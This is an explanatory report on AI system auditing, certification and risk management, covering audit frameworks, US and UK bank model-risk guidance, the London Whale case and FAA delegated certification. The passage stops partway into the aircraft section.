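# Combining audit, certification and risk management for AI systems in one institution

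## What auditing, certification and risk management do, and what combining them means

Risk management, audit and certification are three ways of checking an artificial intelligence (AI) system that makes or shapes decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Risk management is the continuous work of finding, measuring, reducing and monitoring what can go wrong, and the people who run the system do it or pay for it. In an audit, someone who did not do the work examines evidence about it against stated criteria. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Others may rely on that statement, and the body can withdraw it.

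Researchers, lawmakers and companies have proposed various ways to combine these functions for AI, some within a single institution. Whether combining them improves the checks on AI systems depends on which functions are combined and who then performs them.

### The question behind each function

Risk management is the work of identifying what could go wrong with an AI system and dealing with it. It starts before anyone builds or buys the system and continues for as long as anyone uses it. It mostly produces working material: a list of risks, test results, alarm thresholds, a decision to change the system or switch it off. Managers and boards are the main readers.

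An auditor checks evidence to see whether an organisation does what it claims or what a rule requires. Audits happen at intervals or after an incident, and they end in findings or an opinion that a board, a customer, a regulator or the public may rely on. Under the definition in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards organisations publish for this field, the criteria must exist before the audit begins. For new technology, such criteria often don't exist. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, therefore distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with a fixed rule, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how the system works and where it might fail. They think compliance audits alone cannot give adequate assurance about language models.

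Certification serves people who will never see the evidence, such as buyers who want to know whether they can safely rely on a product without testing it. The certifier issues a certificate with a stated scope, usually before the product is sold or used. A certificate is weaker than many buyers suppose. ISO/IEC note that it conveys assurance but is not, by itself, a contractual or legal guarantee.

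Audit and certification overlap because an audit is one way to gather the evidence a certifier needs to make a decision. They are still separate acts, since an audit can end with a list of faults and no certificate. Certification also needs a standard fixed in advance and institutional arrangements that protect the integrity of the process, as Mökander and colleagues point out.

Writers use "audit" to mean different things, which causes confusion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for a mostly punitive examination of outcomes after deployment, and uses "assurance" for a constructive examination of processes and outcomes throughout a system's life. Mökander and colleagues call both of these audits. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023), written by a University of Tokyo study group with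 several members from the accounting firm Deloitte, distinguishes audits of the AI system itself from audits of the internal controls of the organisation that provides it. A hiring tool could pass the first kind of audit while its provider fails the second, or the reverse.

The Tokyo group also distinguish statutory audits from voluntary ones. Japan had no statutory audit specifically for AI when they wrote, but an auditor of company accounts would still have to examine an AI system that played a material part in preparing them. Because developers keep retraining AI systems after release, the group want audits both before and during operation.

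### Parties, certificates and accreditors

"Conformity assessment" covers any procedure that shows whether stated requirements are met, whoever carries it out. It is first-party assessment when the maker does the checking, second-party when a customer does, and third-party when a body independent of both does. The maker's own statement of conformity is called a "declaration", and only a third party's statement counts as certification.

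The labels "first party", "second party" and "third party" alone show little about how independent a check is. Under ISO/IEC's wording, a consultant from another firm does first-party work if the maker hires and controls them. The examples of second parties include consumer-protection regulators, because they represent users' interests. Kim and colleagues use "third party" much more loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so an employee in another department might qualify.

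ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that no client controls is independent, but it may well lack impartiality if one client supplies half its income.

Certification can cover an organisation's management system or a product. Management system certification covers an organisation's policies, the duties it assigns, its records and how it reviews its mistakes. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, describes the benefit as a basis for confidence that an organisation's objectives are appropriate and that it will achieve them. Product certification covers the product itself, such as one version of a model tested against a stated level of accuracy. A developer with an excellent management system can still ship a bad model, so a buyer cannot infer a model's error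 rate from a management system certificate. ISO/IEC's draft guide to certification schemes, *Conformity assessment* (2025), gives each type its own annex. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard of this family, is for management systems. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone against them, which is done by outside bodies.

Auditing and certifying bodies are themselves checked through accreditation, which is official recognition that a body is competent and impartial. Accreditation applies to specific activities, so a body accredited to certify management systems is not thereby accredited to test credit models. The accreditor's authority may come from government, but ISO/IEC also allow it to come from contracts or market acceptance.

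Accreditation for auditors of the most capable AI has so far only been proposed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the accounting firms that audit listed companies. This body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

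### The three lines model

Individual firms usually divide these duties according to the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) issued the current version as a revision of the older "three lines of defence" and updated it in September 2024. The first line is the people who deliver the product or service and manage its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit.

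The IIA intends its lines as roles rather than organisational units, so one team, or even one person, may have both first- and second-line duties. Risk specialists are never fully independent of management, whoever they report to, because their advice contributes to management's decisions.

Internal audit is under a stricter rule. It takes no management decisions and gives no assurance on any activity for which it is, or recently was, responsible. If a board asks its head of internal audit to run part of compliance as well, a qualified outsider has to provide the assurance on that part. The rule is meant to prevent self-review, which is judging work that one designed, advised on or approved. The rule allows contact between auditors and managers. The IIA writes that "independence does not imply isolation", and it wants the two to talk regularly so that they don't duplicate work or leave gaps.

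### What each actor can see and compel

When checking extends beyond one firm, more organisations become involved. The table gives the usual position of each, though particular laws and contracts change it.

| Actor | What it can usually see | What it can usually compel |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which builds the system | Code, training data and its own tests, but little of what happens after sale unless customers report back | Changes to its own product, and terms of use by contract |
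| Deployer, which uses the system on customers, staff or the public | Its own cases and their outcomes; for a bought system, often neither code nor training data | An end to its own use of the system; from the developer, only what the contract grants |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the organisation under audit, or the law, opens to it | Very little, though it can refuse a clean opinion |
| Certifier | The applicant's evidence and the results of its own tests or visits | Corrections, as the price of getting or keeping a certificate |
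| Accreditor | The certifier's or auditor's methods, staff and files, seldom the AI system | Loss of accreditation |
| Insurer | Applications, claims and losses across many customers | Conditions of cover, through price or refusal |
| Regulator | What statute lets it demand, often after harm has occurred | Fines, orders or a ban, within its legal powers |

The parties in this table that know about a problem rarely have the power to force a fix. The developer and the deployer know most, but each sees only part of what happens, and neither has much reason to publish a failure. The regulator can force a change but tends to learn of problems late. Auditors face a similar difficulty. External auditors, as Mökander and colleagues describe them, often lack access to a company's internal processes. Internal auditors have that access, but the risk of collusion is higher, and managers can ignore their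 advice when it threatens the business. Much of the appeal of combining functions is the hope that one institution could have both an insider's access and an outsider's independence.

### Three meanings of "one institution"

Proposals to put the functions "in one institution" can mean different things. One is a single firm with separate departments, as in the three lines model. The departments share an employer and a board, so the arrangement depends on whether staff can report bad news to their superiors without losing their jobs.

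Combining these functions can also mean having one outside body do several jobs for the same client, such as auditing, certifying and perhaps advising or insuring it. Such a body does not report to the client's management, but it still depends on the client for income, because the organisation under audit usually chooses and pays its auditor.

The institution may instead be a public authority that writes rules, licenses systems, inspects them and punishes breaches. It has legal powers that no private body has, and it doesn't have to compete for clients. But it may lack money or expertise, and finding fault with a system it licensed could embarrass it.

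An argument that works for one of these meanings may fail for another. For example, independent funding protects an outside certifier but not an internal audit team whose head the chief executive can sideline. In another important arrangement, which fits none of the three meanings, separate organisations share a duty to pass evidence to each other.

### A credit model that misses its forecast

Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model from an outside developer. A certifier has certified the model for consumer lending, using the criterion that the actual default rate stays within one percentage point of the forecast. The model predicted that 4% of borrowers would default within a year, so the lender expected about 400 defaults on its 10,000 loans. It now sees 600, or 6%.

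Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If borrowers default independently, the count should typically differ from 400 by about 20 (the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 19.6), but the lender's prediction was off by 200. With only 100 loans, six defaults instead of four could easily have been chance. Real borrowers are not independent, since a recession hits many of them at once, so a bad economy could still explain the gap, and someone has to investigate.

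The lender's risk staff find that 8,000 of the loans went to branch customers and 2,000 to customers of a website that the lender opened after it bought the model. The branch customers produced 320 defaults, or 4%, and the website customers produced 280, or 14%. Both groups live in the same economy, so the model probably works for people like those in its training data and fails for the others. Multiplying every forecast by 1.5 would quickly correct the average to 6%, but the forecast for each group would then be wrong, and the lender would overcharge or turn away good branch customers to subsidise bad website loans. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls this comparison of forecasts with results "outcomes analysis" and notes that a bank may never receive a vendor's code or data.

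When the functions work together, the risk staff stop using the score for website loans and send their breakdown to the developer and the auditor. The auditor checks the figures against the loan records. It also investigates why nobody tested the model on website applicants before the site opened and why it took a year to notice the problem, because the risk staff are badly placed to investigate themselves. Those findings go to the lender's board and the certifier. A certifier can suspend a certificate for part of its scope, so this one suspends it for website customers but not for branches. The supervisor hears of the suspension and asks the other lenders that use the model whether they also lend online. The developer retrains the model, the auditor checks the new version on fresh loans, and the certifier restores the full certificate.

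If the functions are isolated, the risk staff see 6%, apply the multiplier and close the file. The developer hears nothing and keeps selling the system. The auditor, following an annual plan, samples loans from before the website opened and reports that the lender follows its own policy. The certifier reviews only the developer's paperwork, which is in order, and renews the certificate. Apart from the crude multiplier, nobody has done their own job badly, yet the supervisor has a clean audit and a valid certificate on file until losses appear in several lenders' accounts.

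The combined version still involves five separate organisations. They are connected by a duty to pass the file on, a shared way of identifying the model version and the loans, and someone at the receiving end who has to respond. Any of a common employer, a contract or a statute could provide all three.

### For and against joining them

The first reason to combine audit, certification and risk management is that risk staff, auditors and certifiers can all use the same record of tests, complaints and outcomes, and each can see something in it that the others would miss. This matters more for AI than for a product like a pressure cooker, because audit findings about AI go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when it was reached may mislead within days or weeks, as developers adjust models and users change their habits. They want auditors to state the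 assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. This rule requires data from day-to-day monitoring, so an auditor or certifier cut off from risk management cannot apply it.

They also distrust narrow tests. They think risk arises from how software, hardware and a company's governance interact, so a good result for one component can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole.

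Kim and colleagues observe that AI audits are supposed to hold organisations to account but rarely do, partly because auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and miss the organisation around it. Combining audit with certification and risk management makes it harder for a firm to leave problems unfixed, because it could lose its certificate or insurance cover over an audit finding.

Avoiding duplication is a limited argument for combining the three functions, because some duplication catches errors. Making a developer assemble the same documents three times is wasteful. But an auditor who deliberately repeats the risk staff's work, by recomputing the default rate from the raw loan records, can find errors in their spreadsheet. An auditor who accepts their file unchecked will miss whatever the risk staff overlooked.

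The main objection to combining the three functions is self-review. If one outside firm had advised the developer on training data, certified the model and audited the lender, the breakdown by branch and website would reach the right people faster than in any other arrangement. But it would also show that the firm's advice was poor and its certificate too broad, and the firm's own staff would decide how to word those findings.

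Fees make this worse. Private auditors need good relations with technology companies to stay in business, which Mökander and colleagues see as a risk of collusion. A firm that sells one client advice, audits and certificates could lose three sources of income over a single bad finding. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and an urgent search for other ways of paying auditors. The first three measures weaken auditors' financial dependence on their clients, but only a different way of paying could remove it.

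A subtler problem is that institutions defend what they have already approved. This problem arises even in ordinary certification, because under ISO/IEC's definitions the body that issues a certificate is also the one that suspends or withdraws it. Every later review by that body is partly a review of its own judgement, and the more monitoring it does, the more often it faces this conflict. Public funding does not remove the problem, because an agency that licensed a harmful system still has to explain its decision to a minister, even though it has no client to lose.

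Risk management cannot be handed over to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI developers, argues that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. This position serves its members' interests, but it is right, because an outsider who made the daily decisions about a system's risks would in effect be running the system and would also need to be audited.

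Most arguments for combining audit, certification and risk management are about sharing evidence, while most arguments against it are about who judges that evidence. The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because one or more institutions can share records and still have the audit opinion signed by someone who did not build or approve the system.

### Two early designs

Two academic designs gave the idea of connected checks for AI much of its present shape. Neither puts all the functions under one roof.

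Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues published the earlier paper, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, in 2021. The twenty authors came from universities, NASA, the reinsurer Swiss Re and elsewhere, and included a former chairman of the US board that investigates transport accidents. They argue that there were plenty of AI principles but nobody could enforce them, and they propose an independent audit built on three requirements, which they abbreviate to "AAA".

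The first A is for assessments of risk before anyone uses a system. Developers and operators would list the hazards, say how they have reduced them, and review the list when the data or the surroundings change. The second is for an audit trail, like an aircraft's flight recorder. The system would log what it did and in what circumstances, so that investigators can reconstruct failures and near misses. Falco and colleagues would go further than aviation does and require the publication of anonymised incident data. The last A is for adherence to the rules of the place and sector where the system operates. Falco and colleagues propose national oversight boards, one for each industry, to rule on doubtful cases. They admit that this creates more regulatory bodies, but they prefer it to one large regulator.

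In the lender's case, the assessment should have listed the kinds of borrower the model was fit for, and the trail would have recorded which version scored each applicant. The design also ties these documents to bodies that can enforce them, which Falco and colleagues identify as insurers, courts and government agencies. An insurer could refuse to cover a fleet of self-driving cars without a risk assessment, continuous logs and a certificate. A court could treat the audit as part of the standard of care when it decides who pays for an accident. An agency could write the audit into its rules and fine or close firms that ignore them.

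The auditors are the weak point, because Falco and colleagues observe that they were not yet legally liable for a false report and had mainly their reputations to lose. They suggest licensing auditors, with a professional or public body able to revoke the licence. They also want auditors to work with binary rules, under which a system either complies or does not. Such rules suit an insurer, who needs a definite answer, but they fit badly with systems that fail in ways no rule yet covers.

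Mökander and colleagues take up that problem for large language models, which one company trains and many others turn into products. A single audit cannot cover such a chain, so they divide the work into three layers. Governance audits examine the model developer's procedures, incentives, quality management and allocation of responsibility. They require the deepest access, including to staff and internal documents. Model audits test the trained model before release for properties such as performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, and they require access to the model and its training data. Application audits check whether a finished product's purpose is legal and fits the developer's stated uses for the model, and they assess the product's effects on people before and after launch. Outside access is often enough for application audits.

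The layers inform each other. Application auditors start from the limits documented in the model audit. Logs from the application go back to the developer, who should use them to redesign the model and correct its documentation. Governance auditors check that the developer has a working way to receive this feedback. In the lender's case, an application audit would reveal the problem, a model audit would reveal its cause, and a governance audit would reveal that the developer had failed to ask customers about new uses. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits for every developer and use application audits more selectively, with at least a summary of the application audit results made public.

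They see no need for one organisation to do all these audits, and some reason to doubt that one could, because governance audits require knowledge of companies, model audits require technical skill, and application audits require knowledge of a field such as medicine. They describe five options for who should audit, without choosing one: private firms paid by the developer, a government agency, an industry body, non-profit organisations, or an international organisation. An agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, could offer uniformity and independence but might cause delays and reduce innovation.

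Mökander and colleagues insist that auditors be external and also collaborative, working with developers to reduce risks and shape future models. This is hard to reconcile with the internal auditors' rule against self-review, under which an auditor who helped shape a model would have to leave its next audit to someone else. Mökander and colleagues accept that doubts about the independence of collaborative audits are reasonable, whoever conducts them.

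## Banks: model validation and internal audit inside one firm

A large US bank checks its own models, and no certifier takes part. Developers build a model and test it. Validators, who usually work in the risk department, then look for flaws in it before the bank uses it and for as long as it stays in use. Internal auditors check whether this process works. In the three lines model, these groups are the first, second and third lines. Examiners from the bank's supervisor, a public authority, can inspect the work of all three.

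Validation ends in an internal report that lists the model's limitations and supports a decision to use it, restrict it or reject it. The report covers one bank's use of the model, so another bank that buys the same product has to validate it again. Some models need outside permission, chiefly those the largest banks use to calculate their own minimum capital, but an ordinary credit-scoring model does not.

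The current US guidance is SR 26-2, a letter dated 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks.

### How a bank sorts its models

Under SR 26-2, a model is a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a formula that estimates an applicant's chance of default. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, such as a rule that rejects every applicant under 18.

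The bank first considers a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and any weakness in its data. It then considers exposure, meaning how much business depends on the model's output, often measured by the size of a portfolio. It also considers the model's purpose, which is a matter of judgement. The agencies regard models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks as generally riskier than others.

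Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, which largely determines how much checking the model gets. Inherent risk is separate because a complicated model can do little damage if no important decision depends on it. The agencies give no scores or cut-offs, so each bank has to set its own.

Suppose a bank with $200 billion in assets has two models. It bought the first, a machine-learning system with several hundred variables, to approve and price consumer loans. Its own staff built the second, a simple regression that forecasts how many customers will telephone each week. The bank might classify them like this:

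| | Credit-scoring model | Call-volume model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | High: a complex method, assumptions known only to the vendor, little data from recessions | Low: three inputs, a familiar method, years of data |
| Exposure | $8 billion of loans. If defaults exceed the forecast by one percentage point and the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the extra loss is $48 million | A $5 million staffing budget, of which a 10% forecasting error would waste about $500,000 |
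| Purpose | Managing credit risk | Scheduling staff |
| Materiality | High | Immaterial |
| Checking | Full validation before use, then close monitoring | A record that the model exists, and an occasional look at its performance and use |

The second model could become material even if its code stayed the same. For example, the bank might begin using the call forecasts to show a regulator that it could handle fraud reports on time, which would give the model a regulatory purpose. The agencies therefore want banks to keep monitoring even immaterial models for changes in use. They also note that a sound, accurate model can carry high risk when someone misapplies it, as the lender in the earlier example did with its website customers.

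A bank that sorts its models one at a time can miss errors they share. If the models for loan approval, loss reserves and capital planning all rely on the same unemployment forecast, a mistake in that forecast will distort all three. SR 26-2 treats this as aggregate risk, and a bank needs a reasonably complete inventory of its models to see it.

A business unit saves time and money when the bank classifies its model as immaterial, so someone outside the unit needs to check the classification.

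### The three parts of validation

Developers first test the model on borrowers outside its training data (out-of-sample testing) and on a later period than that data covers (out-of-time testing). Validators then examine the results and add their own evidence. SR 26-2 divides the validators' work into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, including its assumptions, its data and its developers' judgements. A machine-learning model may offer little theory to evaluate, and the agencies accept that interpretability measures or a comparison with another model may be more practical. For example, a validator could fit a plain regression to the same loans. If the regression ranks borrowers almost as well, the bank has to explain why its model uses several hundred variables. If the regression does much worse, the validator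 would ask which variables explain the gap and whether they would still be predictive in a recession.

For outcomes analysis, the bank must set the largest gap between forecasts and results that it will tolerate. The analysis is also slow, because a forecast of defaults within a year takes a year to test fully. Validators may therefore have to watch early signs, such as missed payments in the first three months.

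Ongoing monitoring covers changes outside the model, such as new products, different customers, altered data or shifting market conditions. The lender with the new website should have flagged the change on the day the site opened, long before the defaults. The bank can respond by adjusting the model's output by hand (an "overlay"), recalibrating the model or rebuilding it.

Validation generally comes before first use. The agencies allow a bank to use a model before validation if the business need is urgent, but the bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception is reasonable, but the unit that wants the model is likely to be the one claiming that the need is urgent.

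SR 26-2 calls for a bank to validate the models it buys, or have an outside party do so, even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and track the results on its own customers. If it has the vendor customise the model, it should justify and evaluate the changes. A certificate from the vendor could be useful evidence, but it could not show how the model performs on the bank's own borrowers.

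Banks' dealings with vendors also fall under separate guidance on third-party risk, which the agencies are rewriting. On 13 November 2026 they extended the public comment period on the proposal, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

### Effective challenge and the limits of internal audit

The agencies want one bank employee to be able to stop another's project. They call this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risk and bring about changes. Under SR 26-2, the challengers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

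A bank can meet two of these conditions and still get very little from validation. The trading desk will ignore a validator who has expertise and independence but no standing. A committee with independence and standing that doesn't understand machine learning will approve whatever the developers present well. A chief modeller who reviews her own work has expertise and standing, but she will tend to overlook her own mistakes.

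Under SR 26-2, internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff carry out its policies. They would generally not repeat model development or validation. An auditor might look for models missing from the inventory or a validation finding that has been open for two years.

This restraint saves money and keeps auditors from reviewing their own work. The drawback is that auditors who never test a model themselves may check only that the required approvals were signed. They can reduce this risk by recalculating a small sample of the validators' results, which tests the validators' work without redoing all of it. SR 26-2 does not rule this out, since it describes only what auditors "generally" do.

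The supervisor's examiners come last and rely heavily on files the bank's own staff produced. By June 2026 they had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have some of the tools they need even without new rules.

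### What changed from SR 11-7

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued in April 2011 and the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) brought the new guidance into force for national banks. It also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation from the 2011 guidance.

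The new guidance, SR 26-2, reaches fewer banks than SR 11-7, which had no general size threshold. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, and the great majority of US banks are smaller than that. A smaller bank may still need it if it relies heavily on complex models or does unusual business. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the new guidance also defines "model" more narrowly, so it covers fewer models.

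The agencies now state in the document that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. This is a smaller legal change than it looks, because SR 11-7 was also guidance and the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 confirming that guidance does not bind banks. They can still act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. But an examiner who finds a weak validation team now has to link it to such a violation or practice, which may be hard before the bank has lost any money.

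SR 11-7 said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. It linked incentives to pay and to the separation of challengers from developers. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), another law firm's analysis, treats the loss of this detail as a notable shift. SR 11-7 discussed at length separate reporting lines, compensation and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers. The agencies have also replaced its lists of internal audit tasks and board duties with general principles.

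In place of that detail, the agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They still treat independence as a condition of effective challenge and warn of conflicts of interest between developers and validators who report to different managers. The change is sensible for a bank with four modellers, where a separate validation department would be wasteful. It is more doubtful for a very large bank, because an outsider can check a reporting line quickly but has to redo part of the validation to judge its rigour.

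### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's trading losses of 2012 are a useful test of this argument about structure, because SR 11-7 was already in force and the bank had a separate model review group. This account is based on two reports published in 2013, one by the bank's task force in January and one by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in March.

The losses arose in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London traders held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One trader's positions were so big that others in the market called him the London Whale. The bank limited the portfolio's risk partly by capping its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty.

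In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank-wide limit. The office had a new VaR model under review at the time, which it expected to give lower figures. A specialist inside the office had built the model, and according to the task force he had never developed a VaR model before.

The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of January. The reviewers knew that staff copied data by hand between spreadsheets to run it, and that this could cause errors. They approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it never finished doing. They also did only limited testing of the model against past results. The task force found some evidence that the group had hurried under pressure from the office and had become more willing to overlook these faults.

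The office's reported VaR immediately fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, and it was back within its limit.

Part of the reduction came from an arithmetic mistake. To measure how much an interest rate or credit spread had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a spread rises from 4% to 5%, the change is 1 point. Dividing that by the average, 4.5, gives about 22%, while dividing it by the sum, 9, gives about 11%. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halved every movement it affected and made the market look less volatile than it was. Recalculating a few rows by hand would have exposed it.

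The traders kept adding to their positions, and the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The Senate subcommittee put the eventual loss at no less than $6.2 billion.

The faulty model was only one of the causes. Traders chose the positions and reported overly favourable values for them as losses mounted. Managers dismissed or explained away warnings from other risk measures. But the new VaR model removed one of the constraints on the portfolio just when that constraint had begun to bind.

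The later checks failed too. In a January 2013 order, the OCC found that the bank's internal audit of the office's derivatives trading had been ineffective. The Senate subcommittee found that the OCC itself had not followed up when the bank told it in January 2012 that the new model would cut VaR by 44%.

The agencies are right that separate reporting lines cannot guarantee rigorous review. JPMorgan had a separate review group, and it approved a model that staff ran by copying and pasting. But part of the problem was the reviewers' low standing, since they gave way to a powerful office that wanted a lower number. Rules on reporting lines and pay are meant to help reviewers in that position say no, so separation is still worth requiring even though it was not enough at JPMorgan.

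### Generative AI and a promised request for information

The biggest omission from SR 26-2 is generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies exclude both in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models remain covered. A bank's existing risk management and governance should determine the controls for the excluded systems.

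In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request is usually the first step towards further guidance. In June the consultancy Protiviti (2026) described the request as forthcoming, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

The OCC has partly filled the gap alone. *Super Intelligence* (2026), its bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, adopted after an executive order that autumn, and the framework covers quite ordinary systems. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks match their controls to the consequences of a failure, the power they have given the system and the degree of human oversight, more than to technical sophistication. The OCC's example is a simple rule-based agent that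 can start payments, which could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under SR 26-2, the rule-based agent might not count as a model.

The November framework keeps the bank's internal division of labour, with independent challenge and internal audit among its sixteen components. But generative AI is harder to validate because the same prompt can produce different answers and a vendor may update the system after the bank has tested it. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC thinks some principles of model risk management may still apply, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to each use. The framework is for the OCC's examiners only and creates no requirements for banks.

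State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September their umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

Banks mostly like the flexibility. Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). He also pointed out that examiners often judge banks' AI under this guidance and that the old version predated important technology. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). A fair argument for this is that if a bank must put a tool that summarises meetings through the same process as a lending model, its validators have less time for the lending model.

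In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) supported applying the existing principles to banks' AI and asked regulators to clarify how. For generative AI, the agencies withdrew the principles instead.

American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that the guidance leaves banks uncertain, above all about agents. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to face the risks whether or not regulators can write definitive guidance. State attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators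 to scrap related policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of a bank, because the policies could obstruct oversight of risks that AI is increasing.

Regulators also seem worried. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who described stronger efforts to contain AI risks in banking.

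The critics have the better argument about internal audit. A bank's auditors now assess generative AI mainly against criteria that the bank's own managers wrote. They can report that staff followed the policy, but without an outside standard to point to, they have a much harder time telling the board that the policy is too weak.

### The Bank of England's approach

The UK has kept more of the structure that US regulators have dropped. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published its model risk principles, known as SS1/23, in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They apply to UK banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly.

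Independent validation is thus a separate principle. The authority also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, and the UK regime can hold that manager personally accountable. The supervisor can then question the manager when the bank wrongly overrules its validators. Internal audit has much the same job as in the US, which is to assess periodically whether the framework works.

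The UK's SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI, and its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, whereas the US definition covers only quantitative estimates. A bank that runs the same customer-service chatbot in both countries may therefore have to validate it as a model in the UK but can decide for itself what checks the chatbot needs in the US.

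## Aircraft: certification work delegated to the manufacturer

A US bank can start using most models once its own validators are satisfied, but an aircraft manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, has certified it. Even so, the manufacturer's employees do most of the certification work, some of them on the FAA's behalf. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report after an 18-month investigation of two crashes that killed 346 people.

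The FAA uses two main kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves a design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular new aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA delegates powers over both to manufacturers, but a mistake in a design affects every aircraft they build to it.

### From requirements to a type certificate

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which requirements the design must meet. Most come from Part 25 of the federal aviation rules, which covers large transport aircraft. The FAA can add special conditions for features the rules don't cover, and it can grant exceptions. A new version of an old design may be certified under some older requirements. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The agency let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings for the pilots, after Boeing argued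 that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

The two sides then agree how the manufacturer will show that it meets each requirement. The method might be a calculation, an inspection, a laboratory test or a flight. For example, a wing must carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and the manufacturer may show this by bending a real wing until it bears that load. The FAA, or someone acting for it, must then decide whether the evidence is good enough.

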